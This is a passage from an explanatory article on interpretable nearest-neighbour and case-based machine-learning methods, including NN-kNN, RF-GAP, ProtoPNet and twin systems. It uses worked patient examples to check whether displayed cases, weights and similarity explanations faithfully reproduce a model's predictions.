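Suppose the weights on age and oxygen are both 1 and the pair weight is 0.5. A past patient who is 0.4 higher than the query on both features is at a distance of 0.48. One who is 0.4 higher on age but 0.4 lower on oxygen is at a distance of only 0.16, although the differences are the same size. No single number therefore shows how much age counts, because its effect depends on the difference in oxygen. The number of weights also grows quickly as features are added. With 30 features, there are 30 single weights and 435 pair weights.

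Large Margin Nearest Neighbor (LMNN), which Kilian Weinberger and Lawrence Saul set out in a 2009 paper, chooses a few neighbours with the same outcome for each case in advance and adjusts the weights to bring them closer. It also adds a penalty whenever a case with a different outcome is not at least a fixed margin farther away than these neighbours. If the chosen neighbour is at a distance of 1 and the margin is 1, a case with a different outcome at 1.5 adds a penalty of 0.5, and one at 3 adds nothing. LMNN therefore concentrates on cases near the boundary between outcomes.

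### How NN-kNN reaches a prediction

NCA and LMNN learn a distance, then predict by ordinary nearest-neighbour voting. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, by Ye and colleagues, describes NN-kNN, which also learns case weights that set how much each past case counts in the vote. Its feature weights can differ from one past case to another.

Take the earlier query, a patient at (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) on age, oxygen shortfall and past admissions. Patient A, at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), went home, and Patient B, at (0.9, 0.8, 0.4), went to a ward. With invented values for everything the system would learn, the prediction goes as follows:

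1. The system measures the difference on each feature separately. These are 0, 0.5 and 0 for A, and 0.4, 0 and 0.2 for B.
2. It works out feature weights for each past case by mixing a few shared sets of weights. Suppose there are two shared sets, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). A's learned coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, so its weights are halfway between the two sets, at (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). B's coefficients are 1 and 0, so it uses the first set unchanged.
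3. It multiplies the differences by the weights and adds them up, which puts A at a distance of 0.25 and B at 0.06.
4. It turns each distance into an activation between 0 and 1. Each case has its own activation range, which sets how far away a query can be and still activate it.
5. As in the earlier example, it combines activations and case weights into contributions and predicts the outcome with the larger total.

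The activation in step 4 comes from a scaled sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

$$\text{activation} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{8}{R}\,(b - D) - 4$$

Here $D$ is the distance, $b$ is the case's own range, and $R$ is the range every case starts with before training. When $b$ equals $R$, a case identical to the query has an activation of 0.98, one halfway to the edge of its range has 0.5, and one at the edge has 0.02. With a range, remote cases have almost no effect, whereas ordinary nearest-neighbour prediction always uses *k* cases, even if all of them are remote.

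If $R$ is 0.5 and training has left A's range at 0.5 but narrowed B's to 0.4, the results are:

| | Patient A (went home) | Patient B (went to a ward) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights (age, oxygen, admissions) | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Distance | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Activation range | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Activation | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Case weight | 1.8 | 1 |
| Contribution | 0.90 | 0.81 |

A's larger case weight outweighs B's higher activation, so the advice is to send the patient home.

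A doctor who asks how much oxygen counts now gets one answer for A and another for B. This can be sensible, because oxygen may matter more when comparing patients with lung disease than when comparing patients with a broken hip. But it also adds numbers to check. For 1,000 past patients, three features and two shared sets, the system learns 6 shared weights, 2,000 coefficients, 1,000 ranges and 1,000 case weights. Nobody could review all 4,006, though a doctor could look at the numbers for the few patients on her screen.

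The system is supposed to keep feature weights positive or close to zero, so that a bigger difference always makes two cases less alike. The published formula applies this restriction to the shared sets but not to the coefficients. Unless the software also restricts the coefficients, a negative one could produce a negative feature weight, and two patients would then count as more alike the more they differed on that feature.

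### Finding the right weights for the stripes

Checking whether learned weights are correct requires data for which the correct weights are known. Ye and colleagues used two artificial datasets of this kind, called Zebra because the two classes alternate in stripes. Each case has two features, *x* and *y*. In the first dataset, with 110 cases, only *x* matters. In the second, with 220 cases, *x* matters when it is below 100, and otherwise only *y* matters.

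Most standard methods did badly on these two seemingly easy datasets. Ordinary nearest-neighbour prediction, LMNN and a standard neural network mostly had accuracies below 70 per cent. NCA also did badly on the second dataset but reached 98.1 per cent on the first. With four shared sets of weights, NN-kNN reached 98.2 per cent on the first dataset and 93.2 per cent on the second. With two or more sets on the second dataset, NN-kNN correctly learned one set that ignores *x* and another that ignores *y*.

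With only one shared set of weights, accuracy on the second dataset was at best 76.4 per cent, as expected when no single set suits both halves. The result on the first dataset is more worrying. A single set that ignores *y* would be enough there, but with one of the two starting ranges tested, accuracy averaged 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between runs. Training often seems to have missed the right weights, so it can produce a badly set weight even when the records are sound.

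The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because Ye and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the test data levelled off and reported the best settings they found. They explain that the smaller datasets had too few cases for a separate validation set. This problem affects the accuracy figures more than the finding about the weights, which anyone can check against the rule that generated the stripes.

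This is the best case for auditing NN-kNN because there are only two features, both have names, and a weight near zero has an obvious meaning. An auditor who knew that *y* should matter could see immediately that it had little effect on the system's output.

*Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) presents a related system whose weights a person can also inspect. The system, Gradual AA-CBR, is a version of the method that treats past cases as arguments attacking one another. It learns weights for the features, scores for the cases and strengths for the links between the cases, and a diagram can show all of these. Its accuracy was close to a neural network's on four datasets, but it was sensitive to its starting weights.

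### When the features have no names

Photographs don't come with a short list of features, so Ye and colleagues used a neural network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. NN-kNN then treated each number as a feature.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object such as frogs and airplanes, and on SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street. NN-kNN did about as well as the same neural network with an ordinary final layer:

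| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours on raw pixels | 33.9% | 46.9% |
| Ordinary neural network | 68.9% | 87.5% |
| NN-kNN, trained together with the network | 68.8% | 86.7% |
| NN-kNN, added to an already trained network | 58.5% | 75.0% |

The last row matters to anyone hoping to add readable case weights to an existing model, because NN-kNN did much worse when the embedding was fixed in advance. Plain nearest-neighbour prediction on the same embedding did better, at 64.7 and 86.9 per cent. Both networks were small for the field, so these results are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging how accurate image recognition can be.

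A user can see the 128 weights just as she can see the two Zebra weights, but she can do far less with them. Training produced dimensions that help separate the classes, and none of them has to correspond to anything a person would name. If dimension 57 has a weight of 0.8, she can't say whether it should be 0.3, because she doesn't know what dimension 57 measures.

Cases with many features can be hard to interpret even when every feature has a name. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes that when cases have many dimensions, the nearest neighbours themselves may be too complex for a person to interpret directly. A patient record with 300 laboratory values would be an example.

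The displayed cases may also leave out what decided the prediction. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* includes sample explanations for film reviews, which the system rated from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The two past reviews with the highest activation appear under each review. The caption identifies the number beside each past review as its activation and does not mention the case weight. In the hospital example, such a display would show 0.81 for the ward patient and 0.50 for the patient who went home, next to advice to discharge.

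A bigger gap is that two of the three sample explanations show none of the past reviews that supported the prediction. A past review only adds to the total for its own rating. For the review "I loved looking at this movie", the system correctly predicted a rating of 1 but displayed past reviews rated 2 and −1, so the support for 1 must have come from reviews that it didn't display. In the other sample, the system predicted 0 and displayed reviews rated −1 and 1.

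To save computing time in the image and review tests, NN-kNN compared each query with only a sample of the past cases, such as 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If the software draws a new sample each time, two users with the same query could see different cases.

Ye and colleagues regard the activated cases as a real explanation because those cases lead directly to the prediction. That is true of the full set of contributions, but not of the top two or three cases alone. Ye and colleagues left a formal evaluation of interpretability to future research, so it remains untested whether people could use the displays to find a mistake.

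### Rewriting a random forest as a vote of cases

A random forest bases its predictions on past cases, though it doesn't look like a case-based method. It contains hundreds of decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the past cases in which some cases appear more than once and others not at all. In each tree, a query follows a series of yes-or-no questions to an end point called a leaf. The training cases in that leaf determine the tree's prediction, and the forest combines the predictions of all the trees.

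Since the trees sort similar cases into the same leaves, the forest also contains a measure of similarity. Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, defined the proximity of two cases as the share of trees in which they end up in the same leaf. But Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, show that if the past cases vote with Breiman's proximities as weights, the result can differ from the forest's own prediction. Their replacement, RF-GAP, fixes this by dividing each tree's vote among the training cases in the leaf. For a new query *q* and past case *j*, with $T$ trees, it is

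$$p(q,j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{c_j(t)}{M_q(t)}$$

Here $M_q(t)$ is the number of training cases in the query's leaf in tree *t*, counting repeats, and $c_j(t)$ is how many times case *j* appears there. To explain a prediction for a training case, the method uses only the trees trained without that case. *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues, 2023) gives the version that counts repeats.

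This example uses a forest of three trees and adds Patient C, who went to a ward. In the first tree, the query's leaf contains B and C, so each gets half of that tree's vote. In the second, it contains only A, who gets the whole vote. In the third, it contains B twice and C once, so B gets two thirds and C one third. Averaged over the three trees, the weights are 0.33 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.28 for C. The two ward patients, B and C, have a combined weight of 0.67, which matches the two out of three trees that vote for a ward.

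Rhodes and colleagues prove that the match is exact when the forest predicts a number, such as length of stay. For predictions of a class, such as ward or home, their proof assumes that every leaf contains cases of only one class. Otherwise, the forest and the weighted vote of cases can disagree. Suppose two trees have leaves in which 60 per cent of patients went home and the rest went to a ward, and a third has a leaf in which everyone went to a ward. If each tree casts one vote, the forest predicts home by two to one. But ward patients make up 40, 40 and 100 per cent of the three leaves, an average of 60 per cent, so the weighted vote of cases predicts a ward. As Rosaler and colleagues explain, the weighted cases exactly reproduce the forest's predicted probability, so the two agree if the forest chooses the class with the highest average probability.

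The forest and the RF-GAP vote had identical error rates on new data for 18 of the 19 datasets tested. On the other dataset, their error rates differed by 2.3 percentage points, which Rhodes and colleagues attribute to random tie-breaking.

An RF-GAP weight therefore has a clear meaning, since it is the share of the prediction that comes from one past case. But many cases can contribute to a single prediction. Rosaler and colleagues at the investment firm BlackRock used a forest to estimate the prices of corporate bonds. On average, it took about 500 of the 7,500 training trades to get close to the forest's estimate, and a model that predicted only whether a price would rise or fall needed more. A trader who looked at the five trades with the largest weights would see a small part of the calculation.

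They found another use for the weights that doesn't require anyone to read 500 trades. For each new prediction, they averaged the forest's errors on the past trades, counting each trade in proportion to its RF-GAP weight. Larger averages tended to go with larger errors on new trades. The average was 36.67 for one badly wrong prediction and 7.23 for an accurate one, compared with 18.27 for the training data as a whole. A large average could warn a user to be careful with a prediction, but it wouldn't identify which similarity judgement was at fault.

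RF-GAP also provides no feature weights. B's weight of 0.39 comes from the questions that sent B and the query to the same leaves, and those questions differ from tree to tree.

### Leaving the weighting to a neural network

Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, change only the last step of a neural network. An ordinary network turns the embedding directly into a probability for each class. Theirs compares it with the embeddings of all the training cases and gives each one a weight of

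$$w_i = e^{-\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the query's embedding and $h_i$ is the past case's. The probability of a class is the share of the total weight that belongs to cases of that class. This is the similarity-weighted average that Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler used, except that a network takes the place of the feature weights. The formula for the weight stays fixed, and training changes the embedding until similar outcomes lie close together.

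For example, three past cases at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 would have weights of 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02. If only the nearest went to a ward, the probability of a ward would be 0.78 ÷ 1.17, or about 67 per cent.

This change cost almost nothing in accuracy. On eight of nine datasets, the result was within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary network, and on the ninth it was 1.4 points lower. The list of all the training cases and their weights reproduces the output exactly, but it can contain hundreds of thousands of entries. Card and colleagues therefore checked how often the nearest cases alone would lead to the full model's answer:

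| Dataset | Nearest 1 | Nearest 5 | Nearest 10 | Nearest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (census records) | 85% | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| Covertype (forest types) | 76% | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Lending Club (loans) | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing images) | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 96% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Subjectivity (review sentences) | 98% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
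| Stack Overflow (question titles) | 81% | 84% | 85% | 89% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 95% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 78% | 87% | 90% | 94% |

For most datasets, ten cases on a screen would nearly always support the same answer as the full model. For the forest types, they would support a different answer almost a quarter of the time, and even 100 cases would do so for about one query in six. The user wouldn't know which queries these were unless the display also showed the answer that the visible cases support. These figures cover agreement only on the most likely class, and Card and colleagues would not expect a handful of cases to reproduce the probability well.

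Low weights on every case also suggest that the query is unusual and the prediction deserves less trust. In one example from Card and colleagues, the model correctly recognised a picture of wide-legged trousers, but the nearest training images had low weights even though they looked similar. Most trousers in the dataset had narrow legs. A user can notice low weights without understanding the embedding, but she still can't learn from them why one image counted more than another, which Card and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to explain.

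Their method requires training a network in a particular way. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, instead start from an ordinary trained network and fit a simple linear model on its embeddings to predict how well each option will turn out. They can write that model's score for an option as a sum over past cases, where each case adds its coefficient times the result recorded for that option.

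The coefficients can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as similarity. If a past patient did well after admission, with a recorded result of 1, and her coefficient is −0.2, her good result lowers the score for admission by 0.2. Yan and colleagues accept the coefficients as a measure of relevance only when none is negative.

The sum also reproduces the fitted model, which may not agree with the network. Yan and colleagues prove that the two choose the same option if the fitted model's highest score exceeds its second highest by more than twice the largest gap between its scores and the network's. If the fitted scores are 0.7 for admission and 0.5 for discharge, the difference is 0.2. The network is then guaranteed to choose admission if the largest gap is 0.05, but not if it is 0.15.

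### Comparing parts of images with prototypes

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies images by comparing parts of them with prototypes, each of which represents part of a training image. Similarly, a bird-watcher might identify a sparrow by its head and wing bars without comparing the whole bird with any other.

For photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet had ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in total. A neural network first divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and produces an embedding for each. For every prototype, the system finds the closest patch and calculates

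$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the patch and the prototype, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the score finite when they are identical. Leaving out $\epsilon$, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The score has no fixed upper limit that a user would recognise, so a 4.6 is only meaningful next to other scores.

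The last layer multiplies each similarity by a class weight and adds up the results for each species. The class weight sets how much a prototype counts for or against that species. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a wing prototype. With class weights of 1, these two would add 10.891 points to the score for red-bellied woodpecker. The system picks the species with the highest total.

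Training has three stages. In the first, the system learns the embedding and the prototypes while the class weights stay at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for every other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of the same species, so that there is something to show the user. Finally, it adjusts the class weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid reasoning of the form "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B".

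Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same networks without prototypes, and in some versions it rose. Chen and colleagues also found prototypes that matched patches from several different species. These usually showed background, and the system could remove them automatically. An auditor would want to find this kind of error, because a patch of sky provides little evidence of a bird's species.

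*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, gives the usual reasons for considering ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple sum, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design. The third depends on whether patches that are close in the embedding also look similar to people, which only tests with people can settle. A user can see from the class weights how much the woodpecker's head counted, but not whether it matched because of its colour, its shape or the angle of the photograph.

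### What each number means

Most of these numbers can reproduce the output, but usually only together with others that a short display leaves out.

| Number | What it means | Does it reproduce the output exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weight | How much a difference in one feature adds to the distance | Yes, with the past cases and the voting rule |
| Pair weight in NCA or LMNN | How differences in two features together change the distance | Yes, with all the other weights, the past cases and the voting rule |
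| Activation in NN-kNN | How close a past case is, relative to its own range | No, because it leaves out the case weight |
| Contribution in NN-kNN | Activation multiplied by case weight | Yes, when added up over every case compared |
| RF-GAP proximity | The share of a forest's prediction that comes from one past case | Yes for predicted numbers and probabilities; for majority votes, if each leaf has one class and there are no ties |
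| Weight in a deep weighted averaging classifier | Closeness to a past case in the embedding | Yes, over all training cases; the nearest ten gave the same class for 77 to 99 per cent of queries |
| Case coefficient from Yan and colleagues | How much a past case's recorded result counts in a model fitted to the embeddings | No, it reproduces the fitted model, which may choose differently from the network |
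| Similarity score in ProtoPNet | How close the best-matching patch is to a prototype | No, because it leaves out the class weight |
| Class weight in ProtoPNet | How much similarity to a prototype counts for or against a class | Yes, with the similarity scores of all the prototypes |

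## Do the cases and weights on display explain the decision?

In NN-kNN, or in a random forest with RF-GAP weights, the contributions of past cases add up to the output, so a full list of them explains it. In many other aids, a neural network makes the prediction first, and a separate program then searches the records for similar cases to show next to it. With either kind of aid, a doctor sees a recommendation and a few past patients.

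An auditor with access to the system can often tell whether the displayed cases produced the prediction by deleting one patient's record from the case base. In NN-kNN, the total for that patient's outcome immediately falls by the patient's contribution. If a network made the prediction by itself, the output stays the same, because the network doesn't use the records after training.

### Finding cases after the prediction

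Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, describe an early program of this kind. It explained a neural network that estimated the alcohol level in a person's blood from their weight, sex, last meal, drinking time and number of units drunk. For each query, the program took four steps:

1. It made many altered copies of the query, changing one feature at a time, and ran the network on each copy.
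2. It fitted a linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the query counting most. The coefficients estimate how quickly the network's answer changes with each feature near this query.
3. It used the size of each coefficient as a feature weight and retrieved the nearest case from the network's training data.
4. It wrote a short text that listed the important features and explained how the differences between the two people affected the result.

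In one example, the network predicted a level of 26 for a man of 79 kg who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes. The retrieved man weighed 70 kg, had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. The text attributed his lower level to the longer time and the smaller amount. It left out the 9 kg difference in weight, which supposedly had little effect. But in another example, where both men had drunk 4.9 units, the text mentioned only a 5 kg difference in weight. A user can't tell from the explanation whether the network really responds less to weight in the first example or the linear model fits badly there.

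Weights that change with the query do have an advantage. When the query described someone who had drunk nothing, the program listed only the amount drunk as important, which is right because body weight can't affect a blood alcohol level of zero.

Nugent and Cunningham wanted explanations that users would find convincing. They mention Dónal Doyle and colleagues, who argued that a case between the query and the decision boundary can be more persuasive than the nearest case. For example, to support admitting a patient, an aid could show a less ill patient whom the hospital also admitted. That is a reasonable argument for admission, but the aid would have chosen the case because it was persuasive, regardless of what the network had relied on.

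*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) uses the term "twin system" for a neural network paired with a nearest-neighbour system. Both work from the same data, and the nearest-neighbour system explains the network using weights extracted from the network. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of earlier pairings, describes a South Korean group's tests of the idea from around 1999.

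Their best method compares cases by contributions, the amounts each feature adds to the network's output. Suppose a linear model multiplies oxygen shortfall by 3 and age by 1. A patient who scores 0.8 on oxygen shortfall and 0.5 on age has contributions of 2.4 and 0.5, and the twin searches for past patients with similar contributions. A neural network has no fixed multipliers, so the software estimates the contributions by tracing the output back through the layers.

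Kenny and Keane measured how often the twin's prediction matched the network's. Over seven datasets, average agreement was 91.1 per cent without weights and 99.0 per cent with the best contribution method. Nugent and Cunningham's method reached 93.3 per cent, slightly less than two methods that used one fixed set of weights for every query.

These figures are less reassuring than they look. Before the test, Kenny and Keane removed the training cases the network had misclassified, and agreement was lower when they left them in. A hospital's records would contain such cases, and an auditor would particularly want to see them. When there are several classes, the method also calculates contributions towards the class the network predicted, so the network's answer affects the search that produces the twin's answer. Nor does agreement show that the twin found the right case, because if both systems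 predict a ward, any ward patient on file would match that prediction equally well. Kenny and Keane accept that their approach is "much closer to justification than transparency".

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, extend the idea to explanations of what would change the prediction and what wouldn't. Suppose a network predicts that a farm will produce 23 tons of grass. The explanation might be that doubling the fertiliser would raise this to 28 tons, or that doubling it would leave the yield at 23. A farmer can check either claim by entering the doubled amount. This tests only what the network predicts, since the real grass may respond differently, but users can run the test without seeing inside the system.

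### Similar, weighted or influential

An aid might display a past case because it resembles the query, because it has a large weight in the calculation, or because the model would have learned something different without it, and a different case can fit each reason.

Suppose a hospital predicts the length of a stay by multiplying a severity score by one number, and picks the number that best fits three past patients by least squares. The number is 1.95, so the prediction for a new patient with a severity of 1 is 1.95 days. The same prediction can be written as a sum of contributions from the three patients:

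| Past patient | Severity | Stay (days) | Distance from new patient | Contribution (days) | Prediction without this patient (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.96 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.99 |
| F | 10 | 20 | 9 | 1.90 | 1.00 |

D has the same severity as the new patient but contributes almost nothing to the prediction. Nearly all of it comes from F, the least similar case. But if the hospital removes F and refits the model, the prediction falls by only 0.95 days, half of F's contribution, because D and E then determine the prediction. A case's influence, meaning the effect of leaving it out of training, therefore differs from both its contribution and its similarity.

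Suppose that F stayed 12 days but a clerk typed 20. Correcting the record would cut the new patient's prediction to 1.19 days. A doctor who saw only the most similar patient, D, would see a correct record and miss the error.

### Testing the choice of cases

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, put 14 ways of choosing an explanatory case through three minimum tests:

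- For the randomisation test, they ranked the training cases by relevance to a query, first with a trained network and then with random numbers in place of what it had learned. If the rankings are alike, the measure ignores the network's learning.
- The same-class test asks whether the top-ranked case belongs to the class that the network predicted.
- For the same-subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two groups. If cats and frogs are in one group, the top-ranked case for a cat should still be a cat.

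Some measures compare inputs or embeddings. Others compare gradients, which describe how the error on a case would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly. Two cases have a high gradient cosine if training on them would move the parameters in nearly the same direction. The influence function also uses gradients to estimate, without retraining the network, the effect of leaving a case out of the training data.

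| Measure | Depends on what the network learned? | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | No | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Cosine of last-layer embeddings | Yes | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Gradient cosine | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine. The influence function did badly because a few training cases with unusually large gradients ranked highest for many queries, whatever their class. The gradient cosine avoids this because it does not depend on the size of the gradients.

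This ranking could mislead an auditor, though. Hanawa and colleagues designed the two class tests to measure plausibility, or whether users would find the explanation convincing. Patient F is an implausible match for the new patient but controls the prediction, so a measure that picked F would be useful. The gradient cosine also has an advantage in the same-class test. In a simple linear classifier, it multiplies the similarity of the two inputs by the similarity of the model's errors on them, and the error similarity can be negative only if the classes differ. Only the randomisation test concerns faithfulness, and it is a weak test because a measure can depend on the network and still pick the wrong case.

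Later research on training-data attribution, which estimates how training cases affect a model, compares the estimates with the results of retraining. Juhan Bae and colleagues reported in 2022 that estimates from influence functions often fail to match what happens when a neural network is retrained without a given case, although they approximate a related quantity well. In 2023 Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced a method called TRAK and evaluated it with a more demanding test. The tester trains many networks on random subsets of the training cases, uses the attribution estimates to predict how the networks' outputs on a query will rank, and measures how well the prediction matches the actual ranking. This test comes closer to what an auditor needs, but it requires access to the training data and enough computing power to train many networks.

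### Why similarity belongs to pairs of features

Even if the aid has chosen the right case, a doctor may want to know which features made it similar. In a weighted distance on named features, each feature adds its own amount to the total, but a distance between embeddings can't be separated by feature in this way.

Suppose each patient has two features, breathlessness and low oxygen, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The aid scores the similarity of patients $x$ and $y$ as $x^\top M y$, where $M$ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. Written out, this is

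$$x^\top M y = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + 0.5\,(x_1y_2 + x_2y_1)$$

The new patient is breathless but has normal oxygen, so $x = (1, 0)$. The past patient has low oxygen but is not breathless, so $y = (0, 1)$. Their similarity score is 0.5 although they have no feature in common. The whole score comes from pairing the new patient's breathlessness with the past patient's low oxygen. Removing either feature lowers the score by 0.5, so crediting each feature with the drop it causes would give a total of 1, twice the actual score.

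Embeddings routinely produce such scores. If the network represents breathlessness as (1, 0) and low oxygen as (0.5, 0.87), multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives the same 0.5. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that similarity depends on an interaction between two inputs, so methods that credit individual features are not enough.

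BiLRP is one of two methods that credit pairs of input features, one from each case. It traces each number in the embedding back to the features in each case, multiplies the two sets of results, and adds up the products across all the numbers. In the example, the first embedding number is 1 because of breathlessness in the new patient and 0.5 because of low oxygen in the past patient, so this pair gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second embedding number adds 0 × 0.87 = 0.

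The other method, integrated Jacobians, starts from an uninformative input, such as a blank text, and moves towards the real one in small steps. At each step it measures how the embedding responds to each feature. It then averages these measurements for each of the two inputs and combines the averages into credits for pairs of features. The exact version, which requires developers to adjust the model first, guarantees that the credits add up to the similarity score. In one example with 50 steps, they came within 0.001 of a score of 0.618. But the total can be right even when the credits are divided wrongly, as it would be if a method gave the 0.5 in the patient example to a pair of features that neither patient had.

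Both methods take a lot of computation because they need two backward passes through the network for every number in the embedding. Explaining one comparison would take 1,536 passes for an embedding of 768 numbers.

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for explaining why a model rates an image and a caption as similar. The method needs no access to the network's internals. It hides random parts of both the image and the caption, records the similarity for every combination of a partly hidden image and a partly hidden caption, and fits a formula with one term for each part and one for each pair of parts. Applied to the two patients, it would find a score of 0.5 when both features are visible and 0 otherwise, and attribute the whole 0.5 to the pair.

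In one example, the strongest link was between the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch showing the word "dollar". Anyone can see that this is a bad reason to match a picture with a caption, and nobody could have spotted it in a list of 512 embedding numbers. But an image of 196 patches with a caption of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 25,425 pairs, so someone has to choose which ones to show.

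A simpler option is to hold one of the inputs fixed. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) proposes a method that hides random parts of one image to find which parts bring it closer to a reference image. When Meijer and Bos compared a bee with a fly, the bee's wings brought the images closer and its stripes moved them apart. This result is valid but narrower, because it doesn't show which part of the fly matched the wings.

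*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) divides up the similarity score in another way. It rewrites the embeddings along axes that are easier to interpret, and the score is then the sum of what the two texts share on each axis. A user could perhaps recognise an axis as a topic, but she would still have to trust that the label was right, and she wouldn't see which words produced the match.

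### How researchers test these explanations

Baniecki and colleagues tested the faithfulness of explanations. In one test, they deleted the parts that an explanation rated most important, which should lower the similarity quickly, and also added those parts back first, which should raise it quickly. In another, they checked whether the fitted formula could rank partly hidden inputs by their real similarity. Their method did better than the existing methods on both tests.

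The third test, the pointing game, combines several pictures into one image with a caption that names the objects. The credit for each word should go to the matching picture. With four objects, assigning credit at random scores 0.25. A leading method that credits single features scored 0.28, and the new method scored between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on its settings. XCLIP, an earlier method that credits only pairs of a word and an image patch, scored 0.92.

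But XCLIP did poorly on the deletion test, so which explanation counts as more faithful depends on the test. The pointing game also assumes that the model connects the right word with the right picture. If the model matched "doll" with "dollar", an accurate explanation of that match would lose points. The deletion test's weakness is that an image with half its patches missing is unlike anything the model normally receives. Baniecki and colleagues can adjust how much of the input the method hides, but the best setting depends on how much the test deletes.

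Meijer and Bos found a similar sensitivity when they compared a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle". The explanation highlighted the wheels when 10 per cent or less of the image was visible in each trial, and the body of the car when 20 to 90 per cent was visible. In their deletion test, removing the pixels that made the bee least like a fly changed the distance a lot, but removing the most fly-like pixels had about the same effect as removing pixels at random.

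Opitz and colleagues conclude that none of the methods for explaining text similarity is guaranteed to be faithful. They suggest treating each method's explanation as a separate piece of evidence. For example, several studies using different methods suggest that text similarity models pay too little attention to negation, and their agreement is more convincing than a single explanation would be.

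### The same predictions with different similarities

A model may not have one learned similarity to explain, although the methods above assume that it does. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for models that learn one list of numbers for each user and another for each item, such as a film. These models predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Developers often reuse the lists to find similar items or users by cosine similarity, which divides the same kind of sum by the product of the two lists' vector lengths.

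A medical aid could do this with patients and treatments. Suppose it represents patient G as (1, 1), patient H as (1, −1) and a treatment as (0.6, 0.3). Now multiply the first number for every patient by 3 and divide the first number for every treatment by 3:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Patient G | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Patient H | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Treatment | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) |
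| Predicted benefit for G | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Predicted benefit for H | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cosine similarity of G and H | 0 | 0.8 |

The predictions are identical, but G and H have gone from unrelated to very similar. No record of how patients responded could show which similarity is right, because both versions fit every record equally well.

Whether such rescaling is possible depends on how the developer penalizes large numbers during training. If the penalty applies only to the predictions, any such rescaling is allowed, even one that gives each item a similarity of zero to every item except itself. If the penalty applies separately to the two sets of lists, the similarities are unique. Steck and colleagues note that models trained with the first penalty often predict new data better, so a developer who cares only about accuracy may choose it even though it leaves similarity arbitrary. They also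 say it remains open whether the unique similarities are the best ones in practice.

"Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?" reports a test on simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups. Different reasonable choices of scale produced very different patterns of similarity between the same items. The paper's proofs cover only linear models, but the researchers expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems because developers combine several penalties in different layers.

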